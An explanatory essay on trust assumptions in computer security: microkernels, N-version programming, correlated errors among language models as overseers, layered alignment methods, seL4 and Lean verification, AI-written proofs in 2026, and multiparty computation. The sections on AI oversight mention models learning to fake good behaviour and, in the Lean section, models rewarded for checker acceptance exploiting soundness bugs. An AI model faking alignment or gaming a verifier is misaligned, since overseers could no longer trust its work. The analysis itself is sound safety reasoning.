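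Because the trusted base depends on the policy, code that leaves the kernel may still be trusted for availability. An application that encrypts its files still needs the file system to return them. In Flicker, McCune and colleagues exclude attacks on availability because a hostile operating system can always switch the machine off. Flicker can also add to the trusted base. Unless the programmer includes an optional protection module, the isolated routine can read and write all of the machine's memory, so the operating system has to trust it. And when a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, keeps its signing key inside such a routine, an attacker who controls the server can't steal the key but can still submit false certificates for signing. The routine therefore has to check each request against a policy, and that policy becomes part of the trusted base.

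### What isolation costs

Calling a service in a monolithic kernel takes two switches between ordinary and privileged mode, while a microkernel needs four, plus two switches between programs. Microkernels of the 1980s were so slow that the idea got a bad reputation, and Biggs and colleagues mention an IBM project that failed at a cost of 2 billion dollars.

Newer designs switch between programs much faster, though the gains vary. In measurements that Heiser cites, a message and its reply took 986 processor cycles on seL4, 2,717 on a microkernel called Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. The hardware alone accounts for 790, so seL4 adds only about 200 cycles, while most of Zircon's delay comes from its design. Heiser estimates that a busy machine making 61,000 system calls a second would use about 4 percent of one processor core for switching. He also compared LionsOS, a small system built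 on seL4, with Linux at receiving network packets and sending them back. LionsOS was faster, even though it needs up to 15 switches between programs per packet and Linux needs 2. Heiser attributes this to LionsOS running less code, with under 1,000 lines of shared network software against about a million in Linux.

LionsOS is for devices with a fixed job, such as a payment terminal, so it can leave out much of what a laptop needs. Heiser acknowledges that a general-purpose version would be larger and more complex, and his group's attempt at one is at an early stage. Chen, Miao and colleagues, who built a commercial microkernel at Huawei, write in *Microkernel Goes General* (2024) that existing microkernels have trouble with speed and compatibility on smartphones and in smart vehicles. The speed objection is therefore weak for a car's brake controller but still serious for a phone.

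Flicker was much slower, mainly because of the security chip. On the 2008 test machine, a user logging in waited 1,221 milliseconds for the password prompt instead of 210, and then about 940 milliseconds after typing the password instead of 10. The rest of the machine stops during a session. Setup time is fixed, so it matters less in longer sessions. It took up 47 percent of a session that did one second of useful work, but 10 percent of one that did eight seconds. McCune and colleagues expected better hardware to shorten these delays. On the old hardware, two extra seconds may be tolerable for an administrator who logs in twice a day, but not for a server that does this for every visitor.

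### Minimizing trust relationships instead

Biggs and colleagues counted flaws in Linux, not break-ins, so their data can't show what they conclude, that monolithic design is a root cause of most compromises. Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, describe an attacker who broke into many universities, research facilities and military sites between 2003 and 2005. At some of these sites, administrators logged in to the servers with full privileges from their own laptops or home computers. The attacker put a modified login program on those computers and collected the passwords, which gave him complete control of the servers with no further effort. Running a verified kernel on the servers would not have stopped him from logging in with those passwords.

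Singer and Bishop propose finding such dependencies before looking for flaws. An analyst starts with whatever the organisation most needs to protect and asks who or what can reach or change it. Each answer is a trust relationship, which the analyst can eliminate, reduce, monitor or knowingly accept. The analyst then asks the same question about each trusted person or thing, moving, for example, from a server to its operating system, then its administrator, then the administrator's laptop. This could go on forever, so the analyst has to stop somewhere, but the remaining trust relationships have at least been written down.

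Their definition of trust is narrower than the one used so far, because it counts reliance as trust only where nobody monitors or controls the thing relied on. A component with a good monitor is therefore less trusted in their sense, although its failure might still break the security policy. They also note that a control often moves trust elsewhere without removing it, as happened when the club's encryption key replaced the drawer.

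The number of relationships is also only a proxy for safety. Singer and Bishop list what an election depends on when people vote over the internet and when they vote on paper at a polling station, and each list has eight entries. They still judge internet voting far worse, and rightly, because the single entry "the voter's home computer" covers as many machines as there are voters, and the election office can't inspect any of them. With paper voting, an observer can check how the ballots are moved by following the car. Singer and Bishop describe their procedure as an illustration, not a working framework. They leave the obvious test to future work, which is to apply the procedure to an organisation that has already done a conventional risk analysis and see what it adds.

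## Is it better to remove an assumption or to add a safeguard?

An analyst who finds a weak trust relationship can eliminate it or monitor it. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, compares these options using the example of a password file. The computer needs the passwords to check people logging in, and an attacker wants to steal them.

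A programmer could hide the file in a protected part of the disk, but that design assumes nobody unauthorised can ever read the file. An attacker might find a bug in the protection, or a way to read the disk that bypasses the programmer's code.

The programmer could also encrypt the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and the design now assumes that no attacker can get both the file and the key. Someone who can read one hidden file can probably read another. The security expert in the dialogue asks why the programmer shouldn't hide seven keys in seven places. The seventh key would add almost nothing, because an attacker who has found the first two has probably found a way to read the whole disk. The extra code could also do harm, since the part that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

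The third design stores no passwords. The computer puts each new password through a one-way hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse, and keeps only the result. At each login it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored one. An attacker who reads the file gets nothing that the login page will accept, so the design no longer has to assume that the file is unreadable.

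A system that stores only hashed passwords still depends on the assumptions that nobody can reverse the hash, that nobody can copy a password from memory just after the user types it, and that users choose passwords that are hard to guess. An attacker who has the file of hashes can hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches. Programmers therefore mix a different random value, called a "salt", into each password before hashing it, so that the attacker has to repeat every guess for each user.

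Hashing replaces a doubtful assumption, that the file will stay hidden, with one that cryptographers have tested hard, so it doesn't really shorten the list of assumptions. Yudkowsky's expert similarly says that "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption". She would still hide the hashed file, in case someone breaks the hash, but she objects to relying only on a series of weak defences. In her example, an amateur applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, and an intern at the NSA cracks them all in an afternoon.

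### The arithmetic

Suppose a safety argument needs ten premises to be true, and each is 99 percent likely. If they are independent, all ten hold with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Removing one raises that only to 91 percent. Removing a weak premise helps much more. If one of the ten is only 80 percent likely, the probability that all hold is 73 percent, and removing that premise raises it to 91 percent. An argument that needs two premises at 99 percent is also more likely to hold than one that needs a single premise at 90 percent, since the two hold together 98 percent of the time.

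Safeguards combine differently, because one working safeguard is enough. If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, both fail 1 percent of the time. But both may be open to a common-cause failure, which is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose such a fault occurs 5 percent of the time and each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time overall. In the remaining 95 percent of cases, each fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

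| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

Whether the premises fail independently hardly matters. If each of ten premises fails 1 percent of the time, all ten hold at least 90 percent of the time however their failures are related, and independence would give about the same figure. But two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time could fail together anywhere from zero to 10 percent of the time. A low estimate of the chance that a whole stack of safeguards fails therefore depends mostly on the assumption that they fail independently, and that assumption needs evidence.

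### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other, hoping that the versions will fail independently. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions do fail independently.

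Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to apply fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical, to radar readings and decide whether to launch an interceptor. It first had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening would not filter out faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests.

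The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on each of two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that if failures were independent, at least two programs would have failed on only about 127 inputs. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher than that.

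About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One task, for example, was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which the first also failed on. Shared background at one university doesn't explain the pattern, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

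Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the 200 tests inadequate, and said that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had come out differently. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the student programmers had tested their programs before the 200 tests, which were used only to screen programs for entry. They added that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults differ. Their best evidence is a NASA-led study of 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own. One of the critics took part in the study, which also found that failures were not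 independent.

Voting still helped. According to the reply, a single version failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, and a group of three about 40 times. The published counts imply that a group of three would have failed only about once per million if the failures had been independent, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and did not show that the method never works.

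Testing can reveal dependence like this when failures are fairly common, but it can't establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli make this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital's discharge letters, supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure.

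### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs from the original missile specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry screen. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per trio. However, one bad program, which two sound partners would always outvote, caused more than half of all the programs' failures, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

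Shared mistakes are also common when models answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. Pairs from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

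Comparing models of different ability is tricky, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show. Zero means that the models are no more alike than that, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

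Both studies probably overstate how much the models themselves, rather than the questions, cause shared errors. Their baselines treat all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, but a question with one very plausible wrong answer will lead unrelated models to the same mistake. Shared errors are just as risky for someone stacking safeguards, whatever their cause. A larger limitation is that both studies used multiple-choice questions, and neither tested whether two models would overlook the same sabotaged line of code.

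Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* voters with average correlation *r* provide *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) effective votes, which is 2.2 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of such models would provide only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The test used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

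Using models from different companies may do little to fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers when they judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between a leading model and one with freely downloadable weights was only 0.07. Mixing the two kinds therefore adds independent evidence, but it did not always produce the most accurate majority vote, perhaps because the vote then includes weaker models.

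### Shared failures among AI safety methods

AI developers also rely on layered safeguards, often called "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a good argument for this approach. No known method reliably makes an AI system safe, and a catastrophe would be so bad that developers need far more reliability than any single method is likely to offer. Nuclear engineers layer their protections for the same reason. Layers help less if they fail under the same conditions, so Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them.

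Three of the methods fit easily into current practice: training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on ratings by another AI model, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. On Dung and Mai's assessment, the same five conditions could defeat all three:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
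- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Using all three together therefore adds less protection than one might expect from three methods. A better pair might be debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only the last condition in Dung and Mai's table threatens both. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, let alone in combination with representation engineering.

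The table records two researchers' judgements, and they call it exploratory. It also conflicts with their text in places. For instance, the table marks one method as free of the risk that AI systems collude, but they write in the text that the method may be prone to it. The table lists conditions without estimating how likely they are, so it can't provide the 5 percent in the arithmetic above. It is more useful as a list of assumptions for developers to check before they count two methods as two layers.

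### When each strategy wins

Removing an assumption is better when another design, such as hashing, can do the job without it and relies on a more solid premise instead. The case for removal is strongest when the system faces an intelligent attacker. In MIRI's illustration, a program accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Ordinary use would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who studies the program might find one and use it every time. Failure rates measured on random inputs, including Knight and Leveson's, are therefore of little help in predicting how often a program will fail under attack.

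Adding a safeguard is better when the assumption can't be removed. The photography club needs somebody to run its server, so it can't eliminate its trust in the volunteer, but it could send a log of every access to a second member. The log has to fail for different reasons than the volunteer does, so the volunteer must not be able to edit it. A safeguard may also bring its own weaknesses. In the common-cause example, the second safeguard cut the failure rate from 10 to 5.3 percent, so it would be worth having only if it caused new failures less than 4.7 percent of the time.

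Layered safeguards work especially well where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. Neither system had to determine which program was right, so only a mistake that both programs made together could get through. The drawback is unnecessary stops, which are less dangerous on a railway than in a hospital ventilator.

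Once two safeguards are in place, the most useful assumption to remove is often one that they share. In the example with a 5 percent common cause, a third safeguard of the same kind lowers the failure rate from 5.3 to 5.01 percent. Eliminating the common cause lowers it to about 0.3 percent with just two safeguards. If a developer's AI safety methods all assume that people can recognise a bad answer, adding a method that doesn't need that assumption would therefore usually help more than adding another that does.

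## What must still be trusted after a formal proof?

A formal proof covers every possible input to a program, whereas testing covers only some and so is little help against an attacker looking for an input nobody tried. The proof's author first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do, and then shows by logical steps that the program meets it. The proof for a real program has far too many steps for people to verify reliably, so another program, the proof checker, does it.

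Suppose the photography club's volunteer wants such a proof for the code that fetches private pictures. The specification might be that nobody receives someone else's private picture. A program that refuses every request would satisfy this, so the volunteer must also specify that owners receive their own pictures. The proof also needs assumptions about the rest of the system, for example that the database returns the right owner's name and that the operating system keeps other programs out of the picture folder.

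After a formal proof, users no longer have to trust the code itself. They have to trust the specification, the proof checker and the model of the environment, which is the set of assumptions about everything the code runs on. This is an improvement if those three are easier to check than the code was.

### The seL4 proof

The main example is seL4, the microkernel compared with Linux earlier. Gerwin Klein, Heiser and eleven colleagues published the proof in 2009. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, code written in a processor's own instructions.

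"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" describes the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification gives the effect of each request a program can make, an executable specification adds the data structures, and the C code is the kernel itself. The paper reports a proof that each lower level refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher level doesn't allow.

R(σ, s) means that state σ of the specification and state s of the C program describe the same situation. Whenever R(σ, s) holds and the C program can step from s to s′, the proof must show that the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. If R holds at the start, it then holds after any number of steps.

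Suppose the specification has a plain list of waiting programs, and the C code stores it as records in memory, each pointing to the next and previous ones. R requires the pointers to represent the same list. To remove a program from the middle, the C code changes two pointers, and the proof must show that this leaves the right list in every case and that no other kernel code damages the pointers. Facts like this, which must hold before and after every request, are called invariants. seL4 needed more than 150 of them, and proving them took 80 percent of the work in the first of the two refinement stages.

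The proof covers anything that programs running on the seL4 kernel might do, including malicious behavior. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or take it over with a malformed request.

The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Heiser and his colleagues estimated that building and proving a second kernel would take eight person-years, about twice the effort of building a conventional kernel with no assurance. Changes can also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of the code, but redoing the proof took a person-year.

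Before the proof, students building projects on the kernel and programmers moving it to a second type of processor had found 16 defects in its C code. The proof exposed another 144. Many were simple slips such as typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### What the 2009 proof assumed

Heiser and his colleagues listed what they had not proved:

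- The compiler, which translates C into processor instructions, works correctly, and their formal model of C matches the language standard.
- The 600 lines of assembly are correct.
- The 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. As Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts it, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches properly. The team checked this by ordinary testing.
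- The hardware works.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that removed the first assumption, that the compiler is correct. The proof shows that the kernel's binary code, the instructions the processor runs, does what the C program does, so it would have failed if the compiler had mistranslated the kernel. It relies on a formal model of the processor's instructions, which must now be trusted instead of a large compiler. It doesn't cover the parts written in assembly, because it compares the binary with the C program.

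Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified* lists further extensions, including proofs for other processors and for the software that sets up a system on top of the kernel. That software is separate from the kernel's own start-up code. No proof about software can remove the assumption that the hardware works.

The specification must also be trusted. Heiser and his colleagues acknowledge that a proof like theirs shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. But they argue that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code, when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts. Researchers can also test a specification by proving things about it. Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel enforces its access-control rules, and that proof would have failed if the specification had let one program use another's permissions.

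### Two field tests

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If most agreed and one differed, that one was probably wrong. This method uses the voting of N-version programming to find faults, so it would miss a mistake that most of the compilers shared.

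"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For instance, one widely distributed version of GCC compiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true.

One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found bugs in it, some of which silently produced wrong code, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. As quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), they found bugs in every other compiler's middle end, the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, but none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence for the proof, but it doesn't cover strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, which Csmith's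 programs didn't contain.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines. Such systems follow protocols for reaching agreement even when machines crash or messages go missing, and programmers often get these protocols wrong. Each system had a machine-checked proof, but Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs after more than eight months of reading code and testing.

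| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carried out duplicate requests twice still passed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The package contained mismatched libraries that made the prover crash. The build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output, so it missed the later one reporting the crash and would approve any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

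In the specification example, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the server's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines of its code, and the proof still succeeded. The developers did not consider this a bug because they understood the guarantee to exclude such protection, but a customer could easily have thought it was included.

The study covers only three research prototypes, and it did not look for bugs in the operating system or the core of the verifier, so it doesn't show that those were sound. Still, it found no protocol bugs in the prototypes, while well-established unverified systems have many. The bugs it did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines where proved code met unproved code, so a team with a finished proof should test that boundary first. The toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

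### How an untrusted author can write a trusted proof

Mathematicians check theorems in the same way. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. The part that does the checking is called the kernel, though it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

A proof that the square of an even number 2m is even must supply a number whose double is (2m)². The number 2m² works, because 2 × 2m² = 4m² = (2m)². The kernel only has to confirm this equality, so it doesn't matter whether a professor thought of 2m² or a language model found it after ten thousand failed attempts. Lampson and colleagues separated finding from checking in the same way when they had a simple procedure verify evidence that complicated, untrusted software had gathered.

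A longer proof works the same way. The author can use any method to find it, Lean breaks it down into elementary steps, and the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. A reader who doesn't trust the author still has to trust four things:

- The kernel. If it accepts one false step of the wrong kind, an author can use that step to prove anything.
- The axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. An author could declare a famous conjecture to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and it flags any gap that the author has filled with the placeholder "sorry".
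- The hardware, and the software that runs the kernel and displays its verdict.
- The match between the formal statement and the intended claim. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is false if the formal version allows zero, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A condition that no number can meet makes a theorem true but empty.

A person has to check the last item, however good the kernel is.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

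In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a false statement. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if the proof's author could run their own code in the same process as the kernel, where a dishonest author already had cruder ways to cheat. For proofs from a possibly dishonest source, the developers recommend a separate checking tool called comparator, which this bug didn't affect.

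Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was false and relied on another kernel bug. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. According to Lean's notes, comparator alone would not have stopped this disproof.

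The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker that didn't share the kernel's bug, by exploiting an unrelated bug in nanoda. A proof written in good faith would almost never trigger two unrelated bugs by accident, but someone can build a proof that exploits both. The two checkers can also share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The notes on another fix describe a bogus proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted, though the developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, was not affected.

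Looking at the axioms would not have exposed the Collatz bug. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a database of security flaws, describes a false proof based on the bug that used no axioms. Some flaws lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in a function that splits text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, not only Lean, including Isabelle, which was used for seL4.

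None of these cases shows that a theorem proved in good faith and checked in Lean is false. Anyone can also recheck an old proof with a repaired kernel, which is much quicker than asking referees to reread a paper. The bugs matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. If developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its work, they reward an exploit as much as a real proof, and the model can try far more unusual inputs than a mathematician would. Running several independently written checkers and comparing their axiom lists is therefore a sensible minimum for proofs by AI.

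### AI-written proofs in 2026

In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI models answer ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. OpenAI published its model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

In August OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, this time with Lean proofs. According to Quartz (2026), none contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company's model produced the arguments, while its staff helped to write them up and formalize them and took responsibility for their correctness. A reader still has to check that each formal statement expresses the right problem,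 but doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the million-dollar prize question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took 17.

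According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the paper in October and found that they contained different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two proofs. If so, the answer is probably right, but the Lean check doesn't support the argument in the paper, so mathematicians who read the paper to learn the method are reading a proof that no computer has checked.

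Navier–Stokes is well suited to formal checking because mathematicians had agreed on a precise statement of the problem before any AI system worked on it. Few programs come with an agreed, precise statement of what they should do, and it is hard to say what one would look like for the behaviour of an AI system.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which its model attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have Lean proofs and 216 do not. For those without Lean proofs, the trusted base still includes the model's reasoning and whoever has read it.

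Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after release. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, correcting proofs, claims and conditions.

The volume of manuscripts makes the unchecked results hard to assess. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Mathematicians could then have started with the results whose steps they didn't have to check. They would still have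 had to judge whether each result was new and important, because Lean checks neither.

A later Infobae report, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worries about the ones without Lean proofs and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious.

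A proof also has to be public before outsiders can check it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until it is public, everyone else has to trust OpenAI and the committee that it is correct.

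## How do cryptographic protocols replace a trusted third party?

People who pay by card rely on banks to keep the accounts, and bidders in a sealed auction rely on the auctioneer not to leak their bids. A protocol is a fixed set of steps that several parties carry out by exchanging messages. When everyone in a protocol must rely on an outsider for it to be safe, engineers call that outsider a trusted third party. For some of the jobs these outsiders do, cryptographers have found protocols that let the participants do the work themselves.

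### Szabo's case against trusted third parties

The computer scientist Nick Szabo made the best-known argument for doing without trusted third parties. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), he argues that a designer who assumes a trusted third party creates a security hole and leaves someone else to fix it.

Szabo had helped to build one kind of trusted third party, a certificate authority. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it receives a key for encrypting what it sends, and it needs to know that the key belongs to the bank. The designers of encrypted web connections assumed that someone would vouch for the key. Szabo found that vouching for keys cost far more than encryption. The encryption software cost a few dollars per user, while Verisign, the most popular authority, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate. Encryption code costs almost nothing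 to run once written, but an authority has to keep paying people to check identities. The authority also decides who may take part, because a site without a certificate can't use the protocol.

Szabo wanted designers to start by listing exactly what the third party has to do and estimating what that will cost. They should then look for a protocol that removes the party or spreads its job over several participants, even if that protocol is slower. If the threat is small, he would rather leave a security hole open than rely on a third party to close it. The SSH protocol, for example, has no authority to confirm a server's key when a user first connects. An impostor could exploit this, but Szabo knew of no case in which one had.

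He also recommended replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", as Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others had proposed. A web user would then be described as vulnerable to every certificate authority that her browser accepts. The new wording means what security engineers already mean by "trusted", without sounding like praise.

The cost argument is now weaker for certificates, because Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued them free since 2015, using software to check that the applicant controls the site. The argument about risk has held up better, as the DigiNotar case below shows. Szabo also concedes that no protocol is completely free of trusted parties, so anyone who removes one should ask what the new protocol relies on instead.

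### An incorruptible referee as the standard

In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) imagined the ideal third party as a god who is on everybody's side. All the participants send the god their inputs, and the god returns the correct results and reveals nothing else.

Secure multiparty computation protocols let people compute something jointly from private inputs. Cryptographers define the security of such a protocol by comparing it, with the participants relying only on each other, to an imaginary version run by an incorruptible third party. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary one (Lindell, 2021, *Secure Multiparty Computation*).

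A plain list of requirements would be easier to understand than a comparison with a referee, but it might leave something out. Suppose a sealed auction requires only that nobody learns anyone else's bid. With some encryption methods, a cheat can turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without reading it, and so win by a dollar without breaking the rule. The comparison with a referee rules this out, because the referee collects every bid before revealing anything.

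Even a trusted referee has weaknesses, and a protocol that meets the standard shares them. If two people want to know who earns more, either can make the referee announce the wrong answer by lying about their salary. If they ask for their average salary, each can work out what the other earns. Somebody still has to decide which questions are safe to ask and, where lying matters, require signed evidence for the inputs.

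### Adding three private numbers

Ana, Ben and Carla have put 12, 30 and 25 euros towards a present. They want to know the total without revealing who gave what. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

Each of them splits their number into three shares. Ana picks 55 and 80 at random and calculates that her third share must be 77, because 55 + 80 + 77 = 212, which leaves 12. Ben and Carla do the same. Each person then keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the others.

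| | Ana holds | Ben holds | Carla holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Ana's 12 | 55 | 80 | 77 |
| Shares of Ben's 30 | 41 | 19 | 70 |
| Shares of Carla's 25 | 90 | 62 | 73 |
| Sum that each publishes | 86 | 61 | 20 |

Each person adds up the column they hold and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 167, which is 67 modulo 100, the correct total. The method works because the nine shares have the same total whether added by row or by column.

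Suppose Ana and Ben collude against Carla. Before anyone publishes, they hold two of her three shares, 90 and 62. Even with unlimited computing power, they couldn't tell which number from 0 to 99 is hers, because each possible number fits exactly one value of the third share, and Carla was equally likely to have any of those values.

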